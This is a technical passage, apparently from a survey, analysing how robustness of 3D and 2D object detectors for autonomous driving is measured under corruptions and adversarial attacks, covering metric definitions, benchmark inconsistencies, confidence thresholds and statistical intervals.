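A second nuScenes-C comes from Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023). In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, they designed 27 corruptions with five severities each and applied them to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Unlike the RoboBEV images, their data include corrupted LiDAR scans. Some corruptions affect the motion of the car or other objects, and others misalign the camera and LiDAR data.

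Their relative corruption error (RCE) has no baseline detector:

RCE = (clean AP − mean AP under corruption) / clean AP

This is 1 minus the robustness ratio. Dong and colleagues calculate it from both mAP and NDS on nuScenes-C, according to the survey *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024). For the RoboBEV results, the formula would give 29% for DETR3D and 45% for Sparse4D, although both have the same mCE.

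DETR3D and BEVFormer appear in both benchmarks, so a phrase such as "DETR3D's corruption error on nuScenes-C" could refer to either. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses the name "nuScenes-C" when reporting mAP on the version with 27 corruptions.

A LiDAR benchmark, *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022), adds a third meaning. According to Song and colleagues, its corruption error is a plain difference:

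CE = clean score − score under corruption

Its mCE is the average of these differences over 25 corruptions and five severities. The constructed pair of detectors shows how far the three definitions diverge. Lower is better in every row:

| Measure | Baseline (0.42 to 0.30) | Candidate (0.50 to 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption error, RoboBEV | 100% | 97% |
| Relative corruption error, Dong and colleagues | 29% | 36% |
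| Corruption error, LiDAR benchmark | 12 points | 18 points |

The candidate is better by the first measure and worse by the other two. An mCE of 18 would be an exceptionally good score in RoboBEV, but in the LiDAR benchmark it means a loss of 18 points.

Benchmarks that share the names mCE and mRR may use different scores and corruptions. *Robo3D* (2023) reports both for LiDAR detectors under eight corruptions: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing laser beams, interference between sensors, incomplete echoes and a change of sensor. Its detection score is mAPH, a version of mAP that also accounts for the direction an object faces. *On the Robustness of 3D Object Detectors* (Albreiki et al., 2022) calculates mCE from mAP on scans of indoor scenes. Neither set of values is comparable with RoboBEV's.

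Comparisons within one benchmark can also be unfair. Dong and colleagues found that detectors combining LiDAR and cameras resisted corruption better and that camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to corrupted images. However, they warn against comparing average scores between sensor types, because each type is tested on a different set of corruptions. For example, they do not test LiDAR-only detectors on camera noise, which could not affect them. If such a detector scored 60 on clean data and 40 under each of 20 corruptions, adding three kinds of camera noise would raise its average under corruption from 40 to 42.6, because it would still score 60 on those three. The researchers therefore also compare the detectors under each corruption separately.

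### Pooling corrupted scans into one AP

All these benchmarks calculate a score for each corruption and then average the scores. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead puts all corrupted scans into one set and calculates a single AP. Each validation scan receives one of six corruptions at severity 4 out of 5: fewer points, additional points, noise in the points' positions, random background points, rain or snow.

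The pooled AP can differ from the average of the separate AP values, as with the mixed corruptions in the test of YOLOv9 to YOLOv11 and RT-DETR. Suppose there are ten cars in rainy scans and ten in snowy scans. In rain, the detector finds all ten at confidence 0.9 and reports ten false cars at confidence 0.5. In snow, it finds all ten at confidence 0.3 and reports nothing else. AP is 100% in rain because every false car ranks below the correct detections. It is also 100% in snow, so the average is 100%.

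In the pooled set, the ten false cars from the rainy scans rank above the ten correct detections from the snowy scans. Precision is 100% for the first half of the cars, but only 20/30 = 67% once the detector has found all 20. The pooled AP is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 67% = 83%

The lower figure is more realistic for a vehicle that uses one confidence threshold in all weather, because averaging separate AP values doesn't show that different conditions need different thresholds. A threshold of 0.4 would miss every car in snow, and one of 0.2 would accept every false car detection in rain.

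Pooling also has drawbacks, because a corruption counts for more if its scans happen to contain more objects, and a single AP does not show which corruption lowers performance most. Each validation scan has only one corruption, so the six corruptions are also tested on different streets.

The results of Han and colleagues depend even more on the training data. They aimed to build detectors that resist corruption and use less memory and computing time. For cars on KITTI, their version of PointRCNN raised pooled AP from 61.0 to 64.4, while clean AP fell from 80.7 to 80.0. But half of its training scans were corrupted with the same six corruptions, at the same severity, as in the test, whereas the original detector was trained without these corruptions.

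Xie and colleagues consider training on the test corruptions unsuitable for RoboBEV because they found that it raised BEVFormer's mRR from 60% to 74% without improving its clean score. Han and colleagues include a fairer comparison, the full-size PointRCNN retrained on the same mixture of clean and corrupted scans. It reached 64.7, slightly more than their own smaller version, so training on the test corruptions can explain the whole gain of about three points. The smaller detector's clearer advantage is that it needs less than half as much memory as the full-size one.

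## A common benchmark for digital attacks, and why average precision misses created objects

A corruption benchmark tests every detector on the same degraded data, but attack studies rarely share conditions because each research group chooses its own images, detectors, attack strength and definition of success. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues, from Université Paris-Saclay and the French research organisation CEA, published a benchmark that runs four digital attacks on seven detectors under shared conditions. They report mAP and two new measures, one for finding objects and one for classifying them, but none of the three reliably reflects created objects.

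### Seven detectors and four attacks

Winter and colleagues tested COCO-trained detectors on the VOC2007 test set, requiring an IoU above 0.5 for a match. All four attacks make small changes across the whole image. CAA and EBAD try to make the detector mislabel objects, and CAA also uses information about which objects usually appear together. OSFD distorts the image features a detector relies on and may cause any kind of error. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the fourth attack, which creates objects by adding the same pattern to every image.

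An attacker calculates these changes on a source detector. In the results below, CAA and EBAD use YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as sources, and the other two attacks use YOLOv3 alone. The last four columns give the share of clean mAP that each detector lost, which is 1 minus the robustness ratio:

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1% | 74.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% |
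| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 18.8% |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 18.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 10.9% |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 19.1% |
| DINO | 89.6 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 2.3% |

The benchmark has no attack designed only to hide objects, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with published code. They also left out patches, whose cost depends on size and appearance, and physical attacks, which are hard to repeat under identical conditions, so a detector that does well on the benchmark could still miss a stop sign with stickers on it.

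### Separating location from class

The first new measure, AP_loc, is average precision with all classes merged into one. A pedestrian labelled as a car counts as found, provided the box fits. The second is the classification success ratio (CSR):

CSR = real objects found with the right class / all real objects

For each real object, the evaluator takes the most confident detection that overlaps it sufficiently and checks its label.

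Suppose a detector finds ten objects, all with the right class and a confidence of 0.9. Four different attacks would change the two measures as follows:

| Effect of the attack | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Four objects disappear | 60% | 60% |
| Four objects get a wrong label | 100% | 60% |
| 40 false objects appear at confidence 0.95 | 20% | 100% |
| 40 false objects appear at confidence 0.3 | 100% | 100% |

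A missed object lowers CSR as much as a mislabelled one, although Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures. To isolate classification, an evaluator would have to divide the number of correctly labelled objects by the number of objects found, rather than by the number of all real objects.

Winter and colleagues also call CSR equivalent to recall, which isn't quite true. If a car has a correctly labelled box at confidence 0.6 and a box labelled "truck" at 0.7, ordinary recall counts the car as found, because evaluators match each class separately, but CSR counts it as a failure. They also give no confidence threshold for CSR, so a detection too weak for a self-driving car to use may count as a success.

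Even so, the two measures reveal differences that mAP hides. These are the relative losses of YOLOv3:

| Attack | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 74.5% | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| CAA | 92.1% | 52.1% | 67.8% |
| OSFD | 91.3% | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| Phantom Sponges | 16.0% | 10.1% | 11.4% |

By mAP, CAA and OSFD are almost equally damaging. But YOLOv3 keeps nearly half of its AP_loc under CAA and almost none under OSFD.

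EBAD mostly changes labels, as intended. It lowers AP_loc from 79.6% to 64.1% and CSR from 85.8% to 42.0%. AP cannot exceed recall, so the detector still finds at least 64.1% of the objects. If both measures use the same detections, at least 22% of all objects have a well-placed box with the wrong label.

Under OSFD, CSR is 25.6% and AP_loc is only 5.2%. The detector still finds at least a quarter of the objects, so its precision over that part of the curve averages at most 5.2/25.6, or 20%. Many false or badly placed boxes must therefore have higher confidence scores than the correct ones. False objects do lower AP_loc in this case, because the detector gives them high scores.

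### A thousand false objects at no cost

Suppose an image contains four real objects, which the detector finds at confidence 0.9, and an attack adds a thousand false boxes at 0.3. The evaluator ranks the detections by confidence, so the four correct ones come first. Each raises recall by 0.25 while precision is still 1:

AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1

The thousand false boxes then reduce precision to 4/1004, or 0.4%. But AP remains 1, because it multiplies precision by the increase in recall, and recall has already reached 1, so each false box adds zero. A car with a confidence threshold of 0.25 receives all thousand false objects, but with a threshold of 0.5 it receives none.

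The scores matter far more to AP than the number of false objects:

| Confidence of the real objects | Confidence of the 1,000 false objects | AP | False objects above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| four at 0.9 | 0.3 | 100% | 1,000 |
| three at 0.9, one at 0.28 | 0.3 | 75.1% | 1,000 |
| four at 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.4% | 1,000 |

In general, AP is at least as high as the share of real objects whose detections rank above every false box. In the second row, three of the four objects meet this condition, so AP could not fall below 75% no matter how many false boxes the attack added with a score of 0.3.

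In a full test set, some of the false boxes would probably rank above low-confidence correct detections from other images. AP would then fall, but the size of the drop would reflect the number of those correct detections, not the number of phantom objects the car would receive.

The same reasoning applies to mAP and AP_loc. False objects don't affect CSR unless one overlaps a real object and has the highest score there.

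### How Phantom Sponges counts its objects

Phantom Sponges produces false boxes with scores low enough that AP tends to miss them. Shapira and colleagues designed the attack to slow the detector by overloading non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. It raises the scores of weak candidates only until they pass the confidence threshold of 0.25, because raising them further has no benefit. It also shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and fewer are removed as duplicates. An optional third component preserves the detections of real objects.

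They measured success by the number of candidate boxes above the threshold, the processing time and the share of the original detections that survive. These are their results for YOLOv5 on driving images from BDD100K:

| Version of the attack | Candidates per image | Time for duplicate removal | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Preserves real objects | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
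| Only creates objects | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

At the image size in the paper's example, YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidates, so the strongest version of the attack pushes most of them over the threshold. On driving videos, it reduced the detector's speed from about 40 frames per second to about 16. This delay can impair a car's driving even if later software discards every phantom object, and accuracy scores don't measure it.

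The candidate count shows the size of the attack, which AP does not. However, Shapira and colleagues count candidates before duplicates are removed, so the count isn't the number of false objects the driving software would receive. To get that number, an evaluator would have to count the final detections above the threshold that match no real object.

Shapira and colleagues do not report the share of detections that are false, but the candidate counts allow a rough estimate. If real objects still account for about 80 candidates, the false share is 99.1% with 9,000 candidates and 99.6% with 19,200. Like FP_ASR in Hi-ALPS, this share barely changes when the number of false objects doubles.

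Other create attacks do reduce mAP sharply because they aim for high scores. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called AFOG, whose object-creating version treats even weak candidates as real objects and tries to raise their scores to 1.0. This version reduced the mAP of twelve detectors on COCO from a range of 42.1–62.9 to 1.4–11.3.

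### Whether the benchmark's phantoms existed

In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, Phantom Sponges lowers mAP by only 2.3% to 19.1%. The drop could be small because low-scoring boxes barely affect AP, or because the attack created few objects.

In the benchmark, the attack lowered YOLOv3's CSR only from 85.8% to 76.0%. Winter and colleagues attribute such small losses to the attack's aim of preserving real detections, but they ran the version that only creates objects, which gives preservation a weight of zero. When Shapira and colleagues tested this version on VOC images with YOLOv5, it produced 18,200 candidates per image and only 3.7% of the original detections survived.

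Part of the gap may come from the confidence threshold, since Shapira and colleagues count only surviving detections with confidence above 0.25, whereas CSR may include weaker ones. The pattern may also have been much less effective in the benchmark's software.

The losses on other detectors support the second explanation. An attack normally does the most damage to its source detector, but Phantom Sponges reduced mAP by 16.0% on YOLOv3, its source, and by 17.2% to 19.1% on YOLOX, FCOS, DETR and Faster R-CNN. Shapira and colleagues also found that a pattern made for YOLOv5 left only 10 candidates per image on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4. The pattern suppressed most of the real objects on these two detectors but did not create large numbers of false ones.

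The pattern may therefore have acted more like strong noise than like a create attack on most detectors in the benchmark. Winter and colleagues report neither a count of created objects nor a control with random noise, so their results cannot show whether it did.

### One attack, two programs

The software can change a result more than the choice of attack. Winter and colleagues ran TOG, the family of attacks whose separate success rates Chow and colleagues defined, on two implementations of YOLOv3. One came with TOG's own code and the other from MMDetection, a widely used collection of detectors. The figures are mAP in percent:

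| Version of TOG | TOG's own code | MMDetection |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Any error | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Hide | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Create | 37.09 | 68.15 |

In TOG's own code, YOLOv3 keeps 2% of its clean mAP under the untargeted attack, while in MMDetection it keeps 78%. Both programs implement the same design, but they may differ in learned parameters, image resizing and pixel scaling, and an attack calculated for one implementation can fail on another. A claim such as "TOG defeats YOLOv3" therefore needs to specify the implementation.

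Even when run with TOG's own code, the hide and create versions did less damage than in Chow and colleagues' tests, which probably used a different trained YOLOv3.

Resizing an image can also remove most of an attack's effect. In tests by Winter and colleagues, DETR's mAP was 80.3% without an attack and 13.23% on images altered by AFOG. After they resized the altered images back to their original dimensions, it was 66.56%. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which probably destroys much of the attack's finely tuned pattern.

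Both figures can be correct for different attackers. An attacker who has broken into the car's computer and can alter the image just before it enters the detector might achieve the lower figure. An attacker who alters the image earlier has to expect the car's software to resize it.

Nguyen and colleagues name incompatible software as one reason researchers have rarely compared attacks under the same conditions. Moving every attack to a common program solves that problem, but the move itself may cause an attack to perform poorly. A benchmark can guard against this by first reproducing each attack's published result in its original software.

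### Why equal epsilons are not equal budgets

Researchers usually limit how much an attack may alter an image and call the limit epsilon (ε). A higher limit generally makes an attack more effective, so a fair comparison needs equal limits. But ε means something different in each attack. In EBAD, it is the largest change allowed to any colour value in the final image, on a scale from 0 to 255. In CAA, it limits the change in each of the attack's many steps, but not the total change. In Phantom Sponges, it limits the combined size of all the changes.

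Winter and colleagues therefore measured the finished images. LPIPS, the measure that compares features extracted by a neural network, indicates how different two images look:

| Attack and ε | Largest change to a colour value | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 0.13 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 0.40 |
| OSFD, ε = 5 | 7 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges, ε = 70 | 90 | 0.23 |

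With ε = 10, CAA changes some colour values over four times as much as EBAD, but the images look altered to a similar degree. OSFD has the smallest maximum change but a higher LPIPS than either, probably because it changes many pixels by close to its limit.

The choice of measure also affects which attack seems more efficient. With ε = 30, CAA damages YOLOv3 more than EBAD does. CAA needs almost twice the budget when measured by the largest colour change, but less when measured by LPIPS.

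Winter and colleagues prefer LPIPS and observe that changes are hardly visible below 0.2 and clearly visible above 0.3. They base these thresholds on their own impression, not a test with viewers. Individual images also vary widely around the average LPIPS, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for CAA at ε = 30. A better comparison would adjust each attack to produce the same LPIPS and then measure the loss of mAP.

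OSFD would probably still outperform the two mislabelling attacks in such a test, because it causes larger losses on most detectors even though its LPIPS is lower than theirs at ε = 30. But on the graphics card that Winter and colleagues used, OSFD takes 44 seconds to prepare an image, EBAD takes 17 and CAA takes 84, so all three are too slow to keep up with a moving car's camera. Phantom Sponges could keep up, because its pattern is prepared in advance.

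### DINO was never the source

DINO, a transformer-based detector with a large Swin-L backbone, loses the least mAP under all four attacks. Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks fail to transfer to detectors like it. They acknowledge that DINO and YOLOX have an advantage because neither was used as a source detector.

This advantage cannot explain the whole result. DINO is also unusually resistant to changes calculated on other detectors. FCOS and DETR were not source detectors either, yet OSFD removed 92.6% of FCOS's mAP and 89.5% of DETR's, compared with 27.3% of DINO's.

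The attack's effect still depends on the source model. When Winter and colleagues calculated OSFD on Mask R-CNN instead of YOLOv3, DINO's loss rose to 40.2%. This Mask R-CNN has a smaller backbone from the same Swin family as DINO's, so its features may resemble DINO's more closely than YOLOv3's do.

Attacks calculated on DINO itself are far more effective. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, target the weights with which a transformer combines information from different parts of an image. They changed no colour value by more than 8 of 255 steps. These are the mAP values for DINO with the Swin-L backbone on COCO:

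| Changes to the image | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8 |
| Random noise of the same strength | 56.2 |
| AFOG | 7.3 |
| Attack by Jayasundara and colleagues | 1.44 |

DINO thus loses 97% of its mAP to an attacker with full access. The percentages are not exactly comparable because the COCO score averages over stricter IoU thresholds than the one in the benchmark, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. The noise control also shows that the changes do harm only if the attacker chooses them carefully.

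An attacker may not need access to DINO. Jayasundara and colleagues calculated their attack on DETR and applied it to a version of DINO, both with a ResNet-50 backbone. The attack cut DINO's mAP by 75%, from 49.2 to 12.19. They also cite *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) for the finding that attacks transfer readily between variants of DETR but much less to Faster R-CNN. DINO's good results in the benchmark may therefore depend on the attacker choosing an unsuitable source model.

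Winter and colleagues considered AFOG, which can use a transformer-based detector as its source, but excluded it because it is sensitive to resizing. The exclusion was reasonable for a benchmark of attacks that transfer, but it left the benchmark without any attack calculated on DINO or DETR.

Transfer may also inflate the benefit of defensive training. Winter and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on attacked images and reported the following mAP values:

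| Training images | No attack | EBAD, ε = 10 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 75.8 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
| Clean VOC images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 8.3 |
| Images attacked with OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 69.1 |

Retraining on clean images alone more than doubled the mAP under EBAD. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between training and test images. The attacks may also have been less effective because they were calculated for the detector's parameters before retraining. Winter and colleagues say they used the same attacks as before, but not whether they recalculated them for each retrained detector. If they didn't, the 69.1 under OSFD shows resistance only to an attacker who doesn't know about the retraining. An attacker who recalculated the attack for the retrained detector could do more damage.

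## Why rankings of detectors change with the measure

Researchers can rank detectors with any of the following seven evaluations. They differ in what they count, what they divide by and what they accept as a match:

| Evaluation | What it counts | Denominator | Match rule | Confidence threshold | Clean reference | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | hidden objects; images with extra boxes | clean detections; all images | IoU of at least t, no value given; no position check for extra boxes | the detector's own | detector's clean output | all objects or images together |
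| Stop-sign videos | frames | all frames | stop sign missed or falsely reported | the detector's own | separate test with a bare sign | all frames together |
| AdvRoad | posters with a false object | all poster placements | centres less than 0.5 to 2 m apart | 0.1 | separate test without a poster | all placements together |
| Hi-ALPS | lost detections; new detections | clean detections; later detections | IoU of 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for others | 0.1 | detector's clean output | within each scene, then over scenes |
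| COCO-C | mAP under corruption | clean mAP | IoU of 0.50 to 0.95 | none | clean mAP | classes, severities, corruptions |
| RoboBEV | 1 − NDS | baseline detector's error | centres within 0.5 to 4 m | none | clean NDS, for mRR only | classes, severities, corruptions |
| Benchmark by Winter and colleagues | mAP; correctly classified objects | clean mAP; all real objects | IoU above 0.5 | none for mAP, not stated for CSR | clean scores | classes for mAP, all objects for CSR |

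No two of the papers match in every column of the table. For example, AdvRoad and Hi-ALPS both use a confidence threshold of 0.1, but AdvRoad counts posters and Hi-ALPS counts detections.

A ranking can change with the object class or the baseline detector. In the clean results of Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, Part-A² has a higher mAP than PV-RCNN, mainly because its AP for pedestrians is 60.4 against 55.7. PV-RCNN is slightly ahead for cars, at 86.3 against 85.7, so an evaluator interested only in cars would reverse the order. In RoboBEV, using a different baseline detector reverses the order of BEVDepth and BEVerse.

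### Two detectors and 100 objects

Suppose there are 100 real objects. Detector A finds 80 of them in clean images and 48 under attack, while detector B finds 60 in clean images and 42 under attack. Neither detector finds anything under attack that it missed in the clean images.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide success rate | 32/80 = 40% | 18/60 = 30% | B |
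| Recall ratio | 48/80 = 60% | 42/60 = 70% | B |
| Objects missed under attack | 52 | 58 | A |

B looks more robust by the first two measures, but a car with B would miss six more objects. B finds fewer objects even without an attack, so the attack has fewer to hide. The ratio of corrupted to clean precision similarly depends on the clean score.

The hide rate and the recall ratio add up to 100% here only because neither detector, when attacked, finds objects it missed in the clean images. If B found five such objects, its recall ratio would rise to 47/60, or 78%, but its hide rate would still be 30%.

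The rates do not show that A is easier to attack. Suppose A finds all 60 of B's objects and 20 more difficult ones. If the attack hides all 20 difficult objects, A loses 12 of the 60 shared ones, or 20%, compared with 30% for B. If the attack hides none of the difficult objects, A loses 32 of the shared ones, or 53%. A does better than B on the shared objects if the attack hides more than 14 of the difficult ones, but the overall rates do not show how many it hides.

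### A different denominator for each detector

Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, report counts that show the same effect in a real experiment. They tampered with 3D Gaussian splats, which are digital scenes built from many small coloured blobs. A blob's colour can change with the viewing direction, so an attacker can make a car look normal from the side but like grass or road from above. In another scene, a stop sign looks like a clock or a soccer ball from certain angles.

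They rendered each scene from many viewpoints and ran six detectors on the images. A view enters the calculation only if the detector finds the object in the untampered scene with a confidence of at least 0.5:

ASR = views in which the attack hides or mislabels the object / views in which the detector finds it when clean

Each detector therefore has its own denominator, as these examples show:

| Disguise and detector | Found when clean | Attack succeeds | ASR | Still found |
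|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass, YOLOv5 | 119 | 77 | 64.7% | 42 |
| Car as grass, YOLOv8 | 50 | 49 | 98.0% | 1 |
| Stop sign as soccer ball, Faster R-CNN | 105 | 49 | 46.7% | 56 |
| Stop sign as soccer ball, YOLOv8 | 117 | 56 | 47.9% | 61 |

With the grass disguise, the attack succeeds in 77 views against YOLOv5 and 49 against YOLOv8. The published detection rates suggest that there were about 160 views of the car. Dividing by all of them would give success rates of 48% and 31%, making YOLOv8 look more robust simply because it rarely finds the car from above. Dividing by the number of views in which each detector finds the undisguised car avoids this mistake.

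A detector can have a lower ASR than another and still find fewer objects under attack. With the soccer-ball disguise, Faster R-CNN has a slightly lower ASR than YOLOv8 but finds the disguised sign in fewer views. Its AP under attack is also lower, at 0.386 against 0.436 for YOLOv8.

The denominators also affect averages over detectors. Hull and colleagues calculate one success rate for each disguise by adding up the successes against all six detectors and dividing by the sum of the denominators. For the car, this gives YOLOv3, with 126 views, two and a half times the weight of YOLOv8, with 50, although they say the method prevents any single detector from dominating the result. The clock disguise has a success rate of 58.6% by this method and the road disguise 50.7%, but both have a success rate of 59.2% if each detector has equal weight.

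### A common set or two denominators

As with Hi-ALPS, an evaluator could make the comparison fairer by using only the views in which every detector finds the clean object, but the test would be smaller and easier. For the car, the common set could contain at most the 50 views in which YOLOv8 finds it, which would exclude at least 69 of YOLOv5's 119 views. Adding a weak seventh detector could shrink the set further and so change the results of the other six.

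The published totals are not enough to calculate the common-set result. If YOLOv5 finds the car in all 50 of YOLOv8's views, the success rate against it in those views could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. It would be 16% if those 50 include all 42 views in which YOLOv5 still finds the car despite the attack, and 100% if they include none of them.

An evaluator could instead keep all the objects and report both the share of clean detections that the attack removes and the share of real objects that the detector misses under attack. These shares are 40% and 52% for detector A, and 30% and 58% for detector B. Readers can then see that B has a lower hide rate but misses more objects under attack.

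This does not produce a single ranking, because B is better by one share and A by the other. The second share also includes misses that the attack did not cause, and it requires a complete list of the real objects. That list is easy to get for a rendered scene with one car, but not for a KITTI scan with unlabelled cars behind the vehicle.

### Choosing the confidence threshold

Hull and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.5 to all six detectors, but equal scores from different detectors may not mean the same thing. Suppose two detectors produce identical boxes, but the second reports the square of the first's score for each box. An attack that lowers an object's score from 0.8 to 0.6 in the first detector lowers it from 0.64 to 0.36 in the second. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack hides the object only from the second detector. If the second detector's threshold were 0.25, the two would keep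 the same boxes in every image.

Raising the score threshold makes it easier to hide a given object and harder to create a false one. But the hide rate counts only objects detected before the attack, so a higher threshold can also lower the rate by removing objects from the denominator. For example, an attack might reduce one object's score from 0.55 to 0.10 and another's from 0.95 to 0.90. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack hides one of two objects, a rate of 50%. At 0.6, the first object is not detected even without the attack, so the rate falls to 0%, although the detector finds only the second object under attack at either threshold.

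A fairer comparison gives each detector the threshold at which it produces the same number of false positives on clean data. These invented results show how this could reverse a ranking:

| Detector | Threshold | False positives per 100 clean images | Hide rate | Create rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 10 | 30% | 20% |
| D | 0.5 | 40 | 20% | 35% |
| D | 0.7 | 10 | 35% | 15% |

At a shared threshold of 0.5, D is better than the other detector against hide attacks and worse against create attacks. Both rankings reverse when each detector produces ten false positives per 100 clean images.

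This method also needs complete labels. If real but unlabelled cars count as false positives, a detector that finds more of them gets a stricter threshold. False positives may be too rare to set the threshold precisely. For example, ten false positives in 1,000 clean images are compatible with a true rate of roughly 5 to 18 per 1,000. Two detectors with equal false-positive rates in clear weather may also have different rates in fog.

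Alternatively, an evaluator can plot the hide rate against the create rate across all thresholds. If one detector has a lower hide rate than another at every create rate, it is better whichever threshold the car uses. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many false objects the car can tolerate. Reducing each curve to a single area would not show where they cross, much as AP can fail to reflect thousands of created objects with low scores.

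The curves can also mislead if the attacker aimed at one threshold. Phantom Sponges raises the scores of false objects only just above 0.25, so the objects vanish at 0.3, but an attacker facing a threshold of 0.3 would aim higher. Hide attacks have the same problem. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) search for a pattern that hides a traffic sign. In their digital tests, the search stops as soon as the sign's highest class score falls below the detection threshold. A slightly lower threshold could make the sign reappear, even though a longer search might hide it again. To compare thresholds fairly, an evaluator has to repeat the attack for each one, which takes much more computing time.

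### Ten successes in ten trials

Small samples can also change a ranking. Zimmer and colleagues tested their attack on real signs by shining an infrared lamp through a printed transparent film. People cannot see the projected pattern, but a camera without an infrared filter records it. Four of the five test scenarios involve a classifier that reads a cropped image of the sign, and only the fifth hides the sign from a detector, YOLOv8. With a stationary camera, this hide attack had a 100% success rate indoors and outdoors.

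Each of these rates is based on ten patterns. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is p¹⁰. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the value of p for which this chance is 2.5%:

p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.69

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. One of the classifier scenarios had a success rate of 80% outdoors (eight out of ten), with an interval of 44% to 97%. The intervals for eight and ten successes overlap widely, so the test does not show that the two attacks differ in strength.

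Zimmer and colleagues also reached 100% in their digital test of YOLOv8, but with 225 images of signs. If those images were independent, the lower bound would be 98.4%.

The stationary tests provide at most ten independent trials. The patterns differed, but they apparently shared one type of sign, and the camera and surroundings stayed the same throughout each test. The intervals therefore apply to other patterns made in the same way for that setting, but not to other signs or streets.

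When Zimmer and colleagues drove past the sign, the hide attack succeeded in 79.8% of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7% at 30 km/h. They do not say how many drives each rate is based on, but one of their classifier results probably comes from a single drive. Its success rate at 10 km/h is 99.4%, which matches a video they describe with one failure in 163 frames.

The 95% interval would run from 96.6% to almost 100% if the 163 frames were independent, but it runs from 2.5% to 100% if the whole drive counts as a single successful trial. If each hide rate also comes from one drive, the difference between 79.8% and 85.7% is no evidence that speed helps the attack.

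### Intervals from resampled views

Hull and colleagues calculate their intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For YOLOv5 and the car disguised as grass, a program draws 119 views at random from the original 119, allowing repeats, and calculates the success rate for that sample. It does this 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting rates, from 56.3% to 73.1%.

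The method fails when every attempt succeeds. With the road disguise, the attack hides the car from YOLOv8 in all 50 views, so every sample drawn from them also has a success rate of 100%. The published interval is therefore 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. The calculation used for the ten infrared patterns gives a lower bound of 93% if the 50 views are independent.

The soccer-ball ranking is also weak. The ASR intervals, 37.1% to 56.2% for Faster R-CNN and 38.5% to 56.4% for YOLOv8, overlap almost entirely, so the data do not establish which detector is more robust. Because both detectors received the same views, an evaluator could compare them more precisely by taking the views that both get right when clean and counting those in which the attack succeeds against only one detector.

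### Why frames and views are not independent

Hull and colleagues warn that their intervals are probably too narrow because nearby views resemble each other, like successive video frames. Even views from opposite sides of the car share its shape, the scene and the attacker's design.

The loss of information can be estimated from the correlation ρ between the results for any two views of the same object. A value of 0 means that the results are independent, and 1 means that they are always the same. For n views of one object,

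Effective number of views = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1 between views of the same object, 119 views provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Even 10,000 views would provide about as much as ten, because more images of the same object do not show how the attack works on other objects.

Results can differ greatly between objects. Hull and colleagues list AP values for three cars disguised as grass. YOLOv8 lost 94% of its clean AP on the first car, 60% on the second and 74% on the third. Resampling views of the first car alone cannot show this variation.

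An evaluator should therefore resample whole objects or scenes. Suppose a test includes ten stop signs with 100 frames each, and the attack hides six signs in every frame and the other four in none. The frame success rate is 60%. Resampling the 1,000 frames gives an interval of about 57% to 63%. Resampling the ten signs, each with all its frames, gives 30% to 90%, which is a better guide to the results for ten other signs.

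The same applies to COCO-C, which contains 75 versions of each photograph. An evaluator who resamples its images should keep all versions of a photograph together, along with the results of all the detectors being compared. The evaluator also has to recalculate mAP for each resampled set, because mAP is not an average over images.

Resampling by object does not help with only one object, because every sample is the same, and with two or three objects the interval is unreliable. Testing more objects solves this, even if each appears in fewer frames. If the correlation between frames of the same sign is 0.5, 100 frames of each of two signs give about as much information as four independent frames, while ten frames of each of 20 signs give about as much as 36.
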